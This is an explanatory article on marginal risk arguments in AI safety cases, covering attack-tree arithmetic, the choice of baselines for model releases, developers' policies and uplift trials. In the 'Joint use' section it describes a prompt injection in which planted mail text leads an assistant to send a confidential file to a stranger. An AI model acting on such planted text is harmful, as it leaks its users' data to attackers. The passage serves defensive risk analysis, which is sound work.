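# Marginal risk arguments in AI safety cases and when they fail

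## What a marginal risk argument claims

Someone making a marginal risk argument claims that a new piece of technology adds little to a danger that exists anyway, without trying to show that the system is safe. AI developers reason this way when they decide whether to release a model, and a firm can do the same when it wants to connect an AI tool to its own data.

For example, a firm might plan to add an AI assistant that reads each employee's mail and the files the employee can open, and answers questions about them. Anyone who knows or guesses an employee's address can already send them mail. Some of it is phishing, which means messages that pose as a colleague, a bank or a supplier to obtain a password, a payment or a click on a harmful link. The firm filters its mail and trains its staff, but someone still occasionally falls for one. Before launch, the security team has to write down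 why the assistant is safe enough. The team argues that the assistant adds little risk because attackers would find it easier to phish an employee, as they already do.

Set out in steps, the team's argument runs:

1. The existing component, the mailbox, is more exposed than the new one, the assistant.
2. An attacker would therefore use the mailbox first.
3. The assistant offers an attacker nothing that the mailbox does not.
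4. So the added risk is near zero.

Written versions of the argument usually include steps 1, 2 and 4 but leave out premise 3, perhaps because people mistake it for a consequence of premises 1 and 2. The argument needs premise 3 because the first two premises concern where an attack begins, while the conclusion concerns how much total harm the firm should expect.

The premises also need different kinds of support. A firm can check premise 1 against its own records, for instance by counting the employees who click on a test message. Premise 2 rests on a common observation among security practitioners. Dark Reading's *Why the Weakest Links Matter*, a trade press article about attacks on software developers' machines and build servers, explains it by saying that attackers have deadlines and see no need to spend time on hard targets when easier ones exist. This is a practitioner's generalisation,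 not a measurement, but few people in the field would dispute it. Premise 3 is a negative claim about everything an attacker could do with the assistant, so no single count or test can settle it.

### Risk, baseline and difference

Risk, in safety work, combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take this sense from the international standards for product safety. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating and regulating AI risk continuously, starts from a similar definition by the US standards agency NIST and turns it into a single number, the harm to expect over a stated period. If p(ω) is the probability of an outcome ω and h(ω) is the harm it does, then

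R = Σ p(ω) · h(ω)

with the sum running over all the possible outcomes. On this measure a 1 per cent chance of losing £1 million in a year equals the certain loss of £10,000, which is convenient for arithmetic even if few finance directors would be indifferent between the two. *CENTRY* also draws out a consequence that matters for everything that follows: risk does not belong to a model in isolation. It can change with the data, the computing resources and the conditions of deployment. The same assistant poses one risk in a law firm full of clients' secrets and another in a bakery.

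Absolute risk is the total probability and severity of harm from a system or group of systems. For the firm, this includes every route to harm: mailboxes, laptops, careless staff and, after the launch, the assistant. Marginal risk is the risk with the new component or release minus the risk in a stated baseline without it. Here, the baseline is the firm as it is today, including the phishing it already faces.

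Suppose, with invented figures, that the firm expects to lose £200,000 a year to attacks now and £204,000 a year once the assistant is running. The marginal risk is £4,000 a year, and the absolute risk is £204,000 a year. The definition of marginal risk doesn't require the baseline to be safe, or even tolerable.

### Exposure and reach

A component is any part of a system that someone can assess alone, such as a model, a tool, a connection or a service. The firm's argument depends mostly on two properties of a component, exposure and reach. Exposure is how easily an attacker or a fault can affect the component. Reach is what the component can read, change or trigger once an attacker has compromised it or it makes an error. The mailbox has high exposure because strangers can write to it. The assistant, in the security team's view, has less because strangers have no account on it. Premises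 1 and 2 are claims about exposure, and premise 3 is largely a claim about reach.

People who measure AI risk have begun to treat reach as a separate quantity. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows the idea of safety buffers from banking regulation, scores a model by multiplying its training compute, its autonomy, and its reach. The reach score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the share of downstream systems and users that the model could affect if it pursued unintended aims, relative to the most widely deployed model in the sector. Reach can grow quickly once someone connects a model to other systems, so the paper proposes a new score whenever reach changes. It also sets a small minimum for highly capable models, so that even one running in an isolated test environment never scores as risk-free. The paper describes the scores as estimates and compares them to the risk weights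 that bank regulators assign to loans.

A mitigation is a measure that lowers the probability or severity of harm. The firm's spam filter lowers the probability, and hiding the payroll folder from the assistant would lower the severity. Insurance against fraud does neither, so Ziosi and colleagues exclude such transfers of risk from their definition. They also distinguish inherent risk, the level before any mitigation, from residual risk, the level that remains afterwards. A marginal comparison normally concerns residual risk, because the firm wants to know how much risk the assistant adds with its access controls switched on.

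### The argument inside a safety case

The security team's document is a small safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power and aviation have long relied on safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed them for the most capable AI systems, to inform "go/no go" decisions such as whether to deploy. It names four parts: the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The system is assumed to be unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe. A list of good practices that the developer followed is not enough, because the case has to be about whether the system is safe.

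Many writers on the subject use a simpler scheme of claim, argument and evidence. In the firm's document, the claim is that adding the assistant does not meaningfully raise the risk of a breach. The argument is the four steps above. The evidence might include click rates from test messages, records of past incidents, and results of attempts to misuse the assistant.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an absolute safety claim, that a system is acceptably safe for a purpose, and a marginal safety claim, that it is at least as safe as some comparator. A marginal claim is supported by arguing that the new system is "no worse than baseline". According to the paper, AI pushes assessors towards this form of argument because there is often no correct answer to test against, and because the people or machines it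 replaces never went through formal certification.

Their worked example comes from government purchasing. Two human reviewers used to score each supplier's bid, and a pilot project replaced one of them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that received the bid and the scoring rules in its prompt. Nobody can say what the "correct" score of a bid is, so the researchers compared the two arrangements on 200 synthetic bids. They wrote the marginal risk as

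MR = R(AI + human) − R(human + human)

Inconsistency between reviewers averaged 3.0 per cent with two humans and 2.8 per cent with one human and the model, which gives a marginal risk of −0.2 percentage points. A gap that small, on 200 artificial cases, is weak evidence of improvement, though the claim only required the new arrangement to be no worse. Consistency is also only a proxy for quality, since two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. The researchers also required inconsistency in the new arrangement to stay below 5 per cent, so their case rests on an absolute limit as well as a comparison.

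Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments and found that marginal claims often rely on a baseline with no statement of whether anyone had ever assured the comparator's safety, or of how much worse a result would have to be to count as failure.

### One system, or many developers

The argument comes in two forms. The first, as in the firm's case, concerns a component inside one system, and the baseline is the same system without it. The second concerns a whole model, and the baseline is a world in which other developers' models are already available. The online essay *marginal risk is bs*, which criticizes the practice, states the second form most plainly. Given that other people are already building dangerous AI systems, the developer asks, "how much worse will I make things, if I build one more?"

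The same four steps serve for both:

| Step | A component inside one system | A model among other developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exposure | The mailbox is easier to attack than the assistant | Other available models are easier to misuse than the new one |
| 2. Choice | An attacker would use the mailbox first | A malicious user would turn to those models first |
| 3. Nothing new | The assistant gives an attacker nothing that the mailbox does not | The new model gives no help that those models do not |
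| 4. Conclusion | Adding the assistant adds almost no risk | Releasing the model adds almost no risk |

In the second form, assessors often put premise 3 in terms of uplift, which is how much access to an AI model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lists "heightened marginal risk" among the features that make a danger suitable for a developer's special safety rules. A model has this feature when it is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools such as search engines. A 2024 framework by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applies the comparison to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Several companies' safety policies also include clauses about rival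 models.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) sets out what must be true for the second form to work when the concern is deliberate misuse. If a company lowers its safeguards to the level of an equally capable rival, the total risk stays the same only if malicious users know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Premise 2 depends on the first two conditions. Premise 3 depends on the third, which is the easiest to overlook in a short statement of the argument.

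The forms differ in practice because the firm controls both of the things it is comparing. If the mailbox is the weak point, the firm can spend money on it. A developer that points to a competitor's poorly guarded model usually has no power to fix that model.

### Why assessors compare at all

Some industries set absolute limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once per billion flight-hours. They also cite the UK nuclear regulator's bounds, under which a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Engineers in established fields can often work towards such numbers because they have long records of how components fail.

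AI has no such record for its worst outcomes. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the threshold for unacceptable risk at a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. At that rate, such an event would happen once every ten million years on average, so no period of trial operation could confirm that a system is below the threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, risk estimates for the most capable models are more often qualitative than numerical, and the numerical ones often come from consulting experts rather than from historical data.

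A difference in risk can be easier to estimate than the total. Williams and colleagues note that relative risk can allow meaningful comparisons even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. In the firm's case, the security team may have no idea how likely a burglar is to steal a laptop, or how good the bank's fraud checks are. As long as the assistant changes neither, both unknowns cancel when the two risks are subtracted. The team is left with a narrower question about the assistant, which it has some hope of answering.

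Researchers have built marginal risk into formal models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review to estimate how each step of a harmful scenario would go without language models, then estimates how much risk they add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes the same approach to a series of cyberattack scenarios, including phishing and business email fraud, and defines marginal risk as the risk added when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. The approach needs historical evidence to set a baseline, and the *Methodology* paper acknowledges that no such baseline exists for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

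Another reason to compare risks, unrelated to measurement, is that every new component carries some risk, so a rule against any added risk would forbid nearly every change, including changes that make people safer. The firm's spam filter reads every message, and an attacker who took it over could read them too. Nobody would remove it for that reason, because it stops far more harm than it is likely to cause. A comparison can account for this by subtracting the risk a change removes from the risk it adds, and the result can be negative. European transport regulation has long used a test of this kind, called "globally at least as good".

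AI developers have a further motive, which the Frontier Model Forum states openly. A company that set its acceptable level of risk in, say, 2023 and never changed it could be at a disadvantage if competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. Threats also change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI, so a limit set in one year may not suit the dangers of another.

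## How much risk one more component adds

The security team wants to know how much likelier a breach becomes once the assistant is running. Suppose, again with invented figures, that attackers have a 0.20 chance (p_old) of breaching the firm through the mailbox in the coming year and would have a 0.05 chance (p_new) of breaching it through the assistant. The mailbox is then more exposed than the assistant, as premise 1 of the team's argument requires. The added risk could still be nothing, a few percentage points, or more than the firm faces today, depending on how the two routes combine.

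Security analysts draw such combinations as attack trees, with the attacker's goal at the top and the basic steps towards it at the bottom. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) calls the connections between them "gates". The attacker needs only one of the steps below an OR gate, but all of the steps below an AND gate.

### Independent routes

If attackers try both routes, and success on one makes success on the other neither more nor less likely, the firm gets through the year only if both attempts fail. The chance of that is (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.05), or 0.76, so the chance of a breach is 0.24. The assistant has added 0.04. In general,

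total = 1 − (1 − p_old) × (1 − p_new)

added = p_new × (1 − p_old)

The added risk is slightly less than 0.05 because the attackers would have got in through the mailbox anyway in one year out of five. It still raises the firm's risk by a fifth, which few security teams would call near zero.

### Substitutes

Other attackers make a single attempt and choose the route most likely to work. Then

total = max(p_old, p_new)

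which stays at 0.20. The assistant adds nothing, and the team's conclusion is correct.

*How hard can it be?* (2024), an analysis of attack campaigns catalogued by the US research organisation MITRE, measures a system's vulnerability in this way. It assumes an attacker who knows every route's chance of success and takes the best one. The paper treats this as a worst case. That is true of the attacker's knowledge, but an attacker who can try the assistant after failing at the mailbox has a higher chance of success, 0.24.

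A survey of attack-tree methods, *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), describes the same contrast in a 2005 proposal by Yager. One of Yager's attackers tries every available action until one works, and the other picks only the one most likely to work. Yager thought the persistent attacker was unrealistic in most situations. Whether he was right depends on how difficult or risky it is to try again.

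### Joint use

The assistant can also create a new route for an attack. Without it, a stranger who writes to an employee usually gains something only if the employee responds. Once an assistant reads the mail, the stranger can try a prompt injection, which is text planted in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. If the assistant can open confidential files and send messages, it might send the stranger a file without the employee doing anything.

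This route needs both components, so it runs through an AND gate. Suppose the planted text has a 0.75 chance of getting past the mail filter, and the assistant then has a 0.40 chance of acting on it. The chance that the route works, p_joint, is 0.75 × 0.40, or 0.30. Leaving aside direct attacks on the assistant, and assuming that this route succeeds or fails independently of ordinary phishing,

total = 1 − (1 − p_old) × (1 − p_joint)

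which comes to 0.44. The assistant has added 0.24, more than the whole of the risk that the firm started with.

The team's original figures don't help predict p_joint, which could be 0.01 or 0.90 even if both figures were exact. The 0.20 reflects how often phishing fools people, and the 0.05 reflects how often an attacker breaks into the assistant directly. Attackers can also build longer routes from more than two parts.

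### What a ranking of exposures can establish

| How the routes combine | Total probability of a breach | With the example figures | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent routes | 1 − (1 − p_old)(1 − p_new) | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Substitutes | max(p_old, p_new) | 0.20 | 0 |
| Joint use | 1 − (1 − p_old)(1 − p_joint) | 0.44 | 0.24 |

The mailbox is four times as exposed as the assistant in every row, so even a careful ranking of exposures cannot determine the added risk.

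A ranking also omits the size of the gap. If the assistant's figure were 0.19, the mailbox would still come first and premise 1 would still be true, but two independent routes would give a total of 0.352. Premise 1 can establish at most an upper limit, and only if joint use is impossible and the assistant leaves the mailbox's own risk unchanged. In that case, the total cannot exceed p_old + p_new, so if p_new is smaller than p_old, the firm's risk will less than double. That limit is useful, but it is much weaker than the conclusion in step 4.

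### Adding severity

These figures don't account for differences in harm between breaches. Suppose phishing typically costs the firm one fraudulent payment of £100,000, whereas someone who controlled the assistant could copy client files and do £1 million of harm. Suppose also that attackers have a 0.20 chance of succeeding through the mailbox each year and a 0.10 chance through the assistant. The expected loss is then £20,000 a year through the mailbox and £100,000 a year through the assistant, so the assistant carries five times the risk even though attackers are less likely to succeed through it.

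Substitution does not help the firm here. If attackers use only one route and choose the most profitable one, they will abandon the mailbox. The firm's chance of a breach then halves, from 0.20 to 0.10, which a team that counted only breaches would report as an improvement, but its expected loss rises from £20,000 to £100,000.

Attackers may not value a breach as the firm does, since stolen files that cost the firm £1 million in lawsuits might sell for very little. Some of the models in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* therefore estimate an attacker's expected earnings from the gain, the cost, the likely penalty, and the chances of succeeding and of being caught. An attacker who reasons this way can prefer a route that is neither the easiest nor the most harmful. Attack-tree analysts calculate the cheapest, most likely and most damaging attacks separately, and anyone who ranks components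 in a safety case should state which measure they used.

### A repaired baseline

Suppose that a year after launching the assistant, the firm buys a much better mail filter and requires a physical key for every login. The chance of a breach through the mailbox drops from 0.20 to 0.02. If the routes are independent, the total chance of a breach is now 1 − (0.98 × 0.95), or about 0.069. Without the assistant it would be 0.02. The assistant therefore adds 0.049, about 70 per cent of the total, and is now the more likely route for a breach, although nothing about it has changed. Even if attackers take only the best route, its contribution rises from zero to 0.03.

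The team's statement that attackers would find it easier to phish an employee was true when the team wrote it, but a sensible step the firm took has since made it false.

Böhme and Moore (2010) describe what happened when UK banks replaced signatures with PINs. Fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But criminals kept cloning UK cards and used them at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud in which nobody presents a card rose much more than the banks had forecast. Before the change, an assessor who compared either weakness with forged signatures at the till might reasonably have called it minor.

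Email phishing has become a less dependable baseline. It was the entry point for 14 per cent of the intrusions that Google's security business Mandiant investigated in 2024 and 6 per cent in 2025, according to Google's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, attributes the fall to better automated controls and reports that attackers turned to voice phishing instead, which accounted for 11 per cent. These are shares of investigated intrusions, so they do not show how often any particular firm falls for a message. But they suggest that a safety case that assumes email is the obvious entry point should give the date of its evidence.

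A baseline can also shift because defenders fall behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that attackers began 31 per cent of the data breaches in Verizon's annual study by exploiting software flaws, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. Stolen credentials fell to 13 per cent and lost first place for the first time in the study's 19 years, though Security Point Break (2026) notes that part of the fall came from a change in how Verizon sorts incidents. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes the rise in exploited flaws to slow repairs. Organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be exploited, down from 38 per cent the year before, and the median time to a full fix had grown from 32 days to 43. A firm that had named stolen passwords as its weakest point would have needed to check again within the year.

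### A bad baseline

With independent routes, the added probability is p_new × (1 − p_old), so it shrinks as the baseline gets worse. The assistant's own figure is 0.05 in every row of this table:

| Risk without the assistant | Risk with the assistant | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.069 | 0.049 |
| 0.20 | 0.240 | 0.040 |
| 0.60 | 0.620 | 0.020 |
| 0.90 | 0.905 | 0.005 |

The last row has the smallest marginal risk, but it describes a firm that is almost certain to suffer a breach this year. A component's marginal risk can be small because the overall risk is already high. The formula also gives the team an incentive to neglect other safeguards, since cancelling the phishing training could make the assistant look safer.

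The arithmetic is correct for the probability that the firm will suffer at least one breach. But a firm can suffer several breaches in a year, and the second often does further harm. In that case the team should count expected breaches, which are p_old + p_new, and the assistant adds its full 0.05 however bad the baseline is. The discount is legitimate only if a second breach would do no further harm, for example because the first intruders had already taken everything. A developer that measures its model against a field of risky rivals gets the same discount, and a firm that adds ten tools one at a time can apply it to each of them.

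### When the argument is valid

For the added risk to be zero, the assistant has to be a true substitute for the mailbox. That requires all of the following:

| Condition | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Same attackers | The assistant attracts nobody who would otherwise have left the firm alone |
| Same asset | Both routes lead to the same money or data |
| Same reach | An attacker who controls the assistant can read, change or trigger no more than one who controls the mailbox |
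| Same cost | An attack on the assistant takes at least as much money, time and skill |
| Same scale | One attack on the assistant hits no more victims than one phishing campaign |
| Same detectability | The firm is at least as likely to notice an attack on the assistant, and as quickly |
| No joint use | No route to harm needs both components |
| A baseline that stays put | The mailbox's weaknesses remain as they are for as long as the team relies on the comparison |

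The assumption the team is most likely to overlook is that the attackers will stay the same. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* includes a short model of a contest between one attacker and one defender. The attacker gives up if the cost of attacking, relative to the prize, is higher than the cost of defending, relative to what the defender has at stake. If it is lower, the attacker keeps attacking and the defender has to make the maximum effort. An assistant that gives access to a large store of client files raises the prize, and could bring back people who had decided that the firm was not worth the trouble. Their attacks would be additional, but the team's argument assumes that attackers only choose among existing attacks.

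Larger attacks tend to be easier to detect. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that an attack on millions of people is hard to miss, so it alerts defenders and attracts competing criminals. A phishing campaign has this drawback, but someone who quietly extracts documents through one firm's assistant may not, and could continue for much longer.

Meeting all eight conditions is still not quite enough to support the team's conclusion. An attacker who fails at the mailbox and moves on to the assistant has a 0.24 chance of success, even if the two routes are alike in every respect on the list. Premise 2 of the team's argument is that an attacker would use the mailbox first, but the conclusion also requires that the attacker then stop.

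### When attackers stop at the easiest route

Economists have studied a related problem, which they call the weakest link. In Varian's main model, several people each put some effort into keeping a system reliable, and its reliability can depend on the sum of their efforts, the smallest effort or the largest. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, illustrate this with a medieval city. If each family guards its own stretch of wall against a siege, the city's safety depends on the laziest and most cowardly family. If champions settle the matter in single combat, the outcome depends on the bravest knight. In a war of attrition, it depends on everyone's combined effort.

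A team that defends the assistant by pointing to the mailbox is assuming that the system is like the wall, which is only as strong as its lowest point. Adding a high stretch doesn't lower that point, and this is the substitutes formula in another form. But Varian finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more people join, because each newcomer may be the weakest. If each component's strength were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the weakest of five would average one sixth and the weakest of ten one eleventh. Anderson and Moore conclude from this that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but more competent programmers, since one careless programmer can introduce a flaw that affects the whole product.

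A firm also doesn't know for certain where its weakest point is. Böhme and Moore model a defender who has only a rough idea of what each attack would cost. The attacker knows the true costs, picks the cheapest attack and attacks only when it is profitable. After every repair, the attacker moves to the next cheapest. In one example with moderate uncertainty, a defender with a single chance to invest should buy 12 defences, while one who can add more later should start with nine. The defender who can wait is attacked in 6.1 per cent of rounds instead of 2.4 per cent, but gets a better return on the money. In this model, the defender waits for attacks to reveal the weakest point and then repairs it. A firm that follows this policy will keep changing its baseline, so the last condition in the table is hard to reconcile with good security practice.

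Laboratory evidence gives some support to the idea that attackers concentrate on one target. In *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018) had volunteers play a game in which the attacker needed to win at only one target and the defender had to hold them all. The game had two versions, with different rules for how the players' forces determined the winner at each target. Theory predicted that attackers would strike at most one target in the "auction" version and every target in the "lottery" version, but they often struck only one in both. An earlier version of the paper, of the same title, gives the frequency of single-target attacks as more than 80 per cent in the auction game and almost 45 per cent in the lottery game. The volunteers were not criminals. They also picked their one target more or less at random, so an attacker who concentrates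 on one component may not choose the one the defender has in mind.

Records of real attacks are more persuasive. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) starts from the observation that an exploit, a technique for taking advantage of a flaw, takes a lot of work to build but little to reuse. It predicts that mass attackers will exploit only one flaw in a given version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to add new ones. Two million attack signatures recorded by the security firm Symantec supported these predictions. Earlier work cited in the paper found that attackers on the web used about 100 of some 50,000 known flaws. For this kind of attacker, the substitutes formula is a fair approximation, and a second flaw adds little risk beside one already in mass use until defenders patch the first and attackers switch to another.

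Mass attackers also ignore many weaknesses because exploiting them is unprofitable. Herley's condition for a profitable attack is E(G) − C > 0, where E(G) is the average gain over all attempts, including failures, and C is the full cost, including the cost of finding suitable victims and turning access into money. Suitable victims can be hard to find. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among the worthwhile victims as among everyone else. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is the name of a dog. A criminal might get into an occasional account that way, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. An assistant that attackers can exploit only with hours of work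 per victim may be safe from mass attackers for the same reason, regardless of how secure the mailbox is.

None of this applies to an attacker who wants one particular firm's files. Herley quotes the traditional rule from a security textbook, that an intruder "must be expected to use any available means of penetration". He objects that two billion internet users cannot each have their own determined attacker, but he accepts the rule for the few who do. Allodi and colleagues likewise set aside specialised groups that study a valuable target and tailor the attack to it. These groups are a small fraction of attackers, but a law firm handling a contested merger should expect to meet one. Such an attacker tries the mailbox, then the assistant, then the cleaner's key card, so the independent-routes formula gives a better estimate of the added risk. The risk from using components jointly comes on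 top of that estimate.

### Cheaper attempts

The case for substitution therefore depends heavily on the cost of another attempt, and AI is lowering that cost. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) explains that attackers used to concentrate on widely used software because developing an exploit cost about the same however many people ran the program. AI agents reduce that cost, which makes small and poorly maintained systems worth attacking too. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a proof-of-concept worm (a program that spreads itself from machine to machine) that works out a new attack for each target. Until now, attackers had to choose between tailoring an attack to one victim and spreading a fixed attack widely. If they can do both, a firm can no longer assume that its less exposed components are too much trouble to attack.

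*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that making flaws easier to find does not automatically lead to more successful attacks. Many of the flaws attackers exploit are already known but unpatched, and defenders can use the same tools as attackers to find and repair flaws first. This is a fair objection to the more alarming forecasts. But the paper's incident figures mostly predate the rapid growth of AI-assisted flaw-finding, as do the Verizon figures above, which stop in October 2025. Neither set can show how attackers choose their routes now that trying several takes little effort.

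Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works out what happens if repeated attempts become independent of one another. At present, a thousand copies of the same attack on one target usually all fail or all succeed, because they are the same attack. If AI makes each attempt different, the chance that at least one gets through is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

where p is the chance that a single defence fails, n is the number of defences an attack must pass and N is the number of attempts. Take one defence that fails 5 per cent of the time. Twenty identical attempts have a 5 per cent chance of success between them, and twenty independent ones have a 64 per cent chance. A second defence of the same quality brings the figure back down to 4.9 per cent. Lohn's conclusion is encouraging for defenders, since a few extra layers can offset an enormous increase in the number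 of attempts.

Asking whether the assistant lets an attacker skip a layer is more useful to the firm than asking whether it is less exposed than the mailbox. If files used to require both a password and a separate approval, and the assistant can fetch them without the approval, the same formula puts the chance of success over twenty attempts back at 64 per cent, up from 4.9 per cent.

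## Choosing the baseline and measuring the difference

The firm's obvious baseline is itself without the assistant, but a developer that wants to release a new model has to choose among several baselines, and the choice can determine the verdict. The developer also needs real figures instead of invented ones, and it can't observe the same year both with and without the model.

### Five possible baselines

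One possible baseline is a world without AI, where people have search engines, textbooks and perhaps a helpful colleague. Comparing against it counts everything that AI contributes. Another is the AI available in a fixed past year, often 2023. This baseline accounts for early chatbots that are already public and that nobody can withdraw, but it leaves out models released since then.

A developer can also compare the new model with its own previous model. This is the easiest comparison, because the developer has both models and can run the same tests on them. Comparing with a rival's model is harder, since the developer usually can't examine it as closely.

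The remaining baseline is human performance. When a model takes over a job, such as scoring suppliers' bids, the obvious comparison is with the people who used to do it. For misuse, an assessor might compare the help a model gives a beginner with the help an expert would give, but this can mislead. A model can be a worse adviser than an expert and still add a lot of risk, because few people who want to do harm know an expert who would help them.

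Williams and colleagues, who describe all of these baselines, say that the appropriate one may depend on the context or the objective. The choice can make a large difference. Suppose a developer asks beginners to break into a practice company network within a week. Without AI, 4 in 100 succeed, compared with 17 using the developer's last model, 21 using a rival's freely available model, and 20 using the new model. Under the developer's rule, the new model needs stronger safeguards if it raises the success rate by 10 percentage points or more. If the rise is smaller, the present safeguards are enough, and if there is no rise, the developer may relax them.

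| Baseline | Success in the baseline | Success with the new model | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4% | 20% | +16 points | Strengthen the safeguards |
| The developer's last model | 17% | 20% | +3 points | Keep the present safeguards |
| A rival's model | 21% | 20% | −1 point | Relax the safeguards |

The new model is the same in every row. A developer that did not choose its baseline in advance could run all three comparisons and publish only the one it preferred.

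Each of the three comparisons has limitations. The comparison with no AI shows how much AI contributes to the danger overall, but it can exaggerate the effect of this one release. If anyone can already download the rival's model, withholding the new one may protect very few people. The comparison with the last model isolates what the new version changes, but it relies on the assumption that 17 per cent was acceptable. The comparison with the rival's model is only as accurate as the developer's knowledge of that model, and it relies on the assumption that attackers could and would use that model instead.

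*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a rise from 4 to 20 per cent and a rise from 0.04 to 0.2 per cent are both fivefold, but the first adds 16 percentage points and the second only 0.16.

The same paper raises the question, not covered in the table, of whether the baseline should include models that competitors are expected to release. If the baseline included them, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

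### Before or after modern AI

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), Alaga and Chen sort the baselines that developers use into two groups. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The invented developer's first comparison uses a pre-AI baseline, and its comparison with the rival's model uses a post-AI baseline.

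Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the companies did not consistently specify which baseline they meant. They ask developers to specify it clearly. Their main worry about post-AI baselines is that each new model can look safe compared with the last while the total risk rises.

The Frontier Model Forum's survey of its members shows that they worded their baselines differently in June 2025. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model, before taking safeguards into account. Microsoft looked at what a model added to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Meta asked whether a model made "net new" outcomes possible, meaning outcomes that people could not achieve with existing resources, including other companies' leading models. Amazon compared its models with "other publicly available research or existing tools", but it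 is unclear whether a rival's chatbot counts as an existing tool. OpenAI and Google also allowed comparison with other companies' models.

The Forum describes the choice a little differently, as one between marginal risk assessments and static historical standards, which are limits a company sets once and never adjusts. It doubts that companies could sustain such limits without standards that bind the whole industry. It objects to marginal assessment because small increases in risk can add up, and because one irresponsible company can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

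This contrast combines two decisions that a developer can make separately, which are what to compare the model with and how large a difference to accept. A company could measure every model against the world of 2023 and still revise its limit as defences improve or threats change. It would then have to announce any decision to accept more risk, whereas with a moving baseline the accepted level can rise without anyone deciding to raise it.

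Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (in effect from July 2026) uses a fixed baseline in its threshold for models that could help create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Under that reading, a competitor's release in 2026 does not change the threshold, though the policy elsewhere allows arguments that take competitors' models into account.

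The policy's threshold for automated research uses a similar baseline. One way to cross it is for AI progress to run at twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the change. The comparison therefore depends on records from before AI gave significant help, which get older each year, and on a guess at how fast people would be working now without AI.

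*California SB 53* (2025), which regulates large AI developers, writes a baseline into law. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risk from information that a model provides if the public can already get it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model behind today's chatbots. A developer can therefore cite a library book to claim this exception, but not a rival's chatbot.

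The rule specifies the type of source but not the date, so the baseline still changes as people publish more. It is also unclear how the exception would treat a web page that someone wrote with a chatbot's help. The exception covers only information, but the same definition also includes expert-level assistance with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model might give such assistance by spotting a beginner's mistakes and explaining what to do next, even if every fact it used was in a textbook.

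### Trials of uplift

Researchers can measure uplift directly with a randomised controlled trial. They assign volunteers at random to work with or without AI, set both groups the same task and compare the results. The control group, which works without AI, stands in for the baseline.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects to calling such trials "uplift studies", because the name implies that AI will help. It recommends that researchers state which AI system they tested, on what outcome, for which people and compared with what. The people and the comparison are easy to leave out when a safety case cites the result.

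Most public trials relevant to catastrophic misuse concern biology. OpenAI and the research institute RAND published early ones in 2024, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI. Those trials tested planning and finding information, as did most public studies of the time, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Someone who can plan an experiment may still fail to carry it out, so Hong and colleagues ran their trial in a laboratory.

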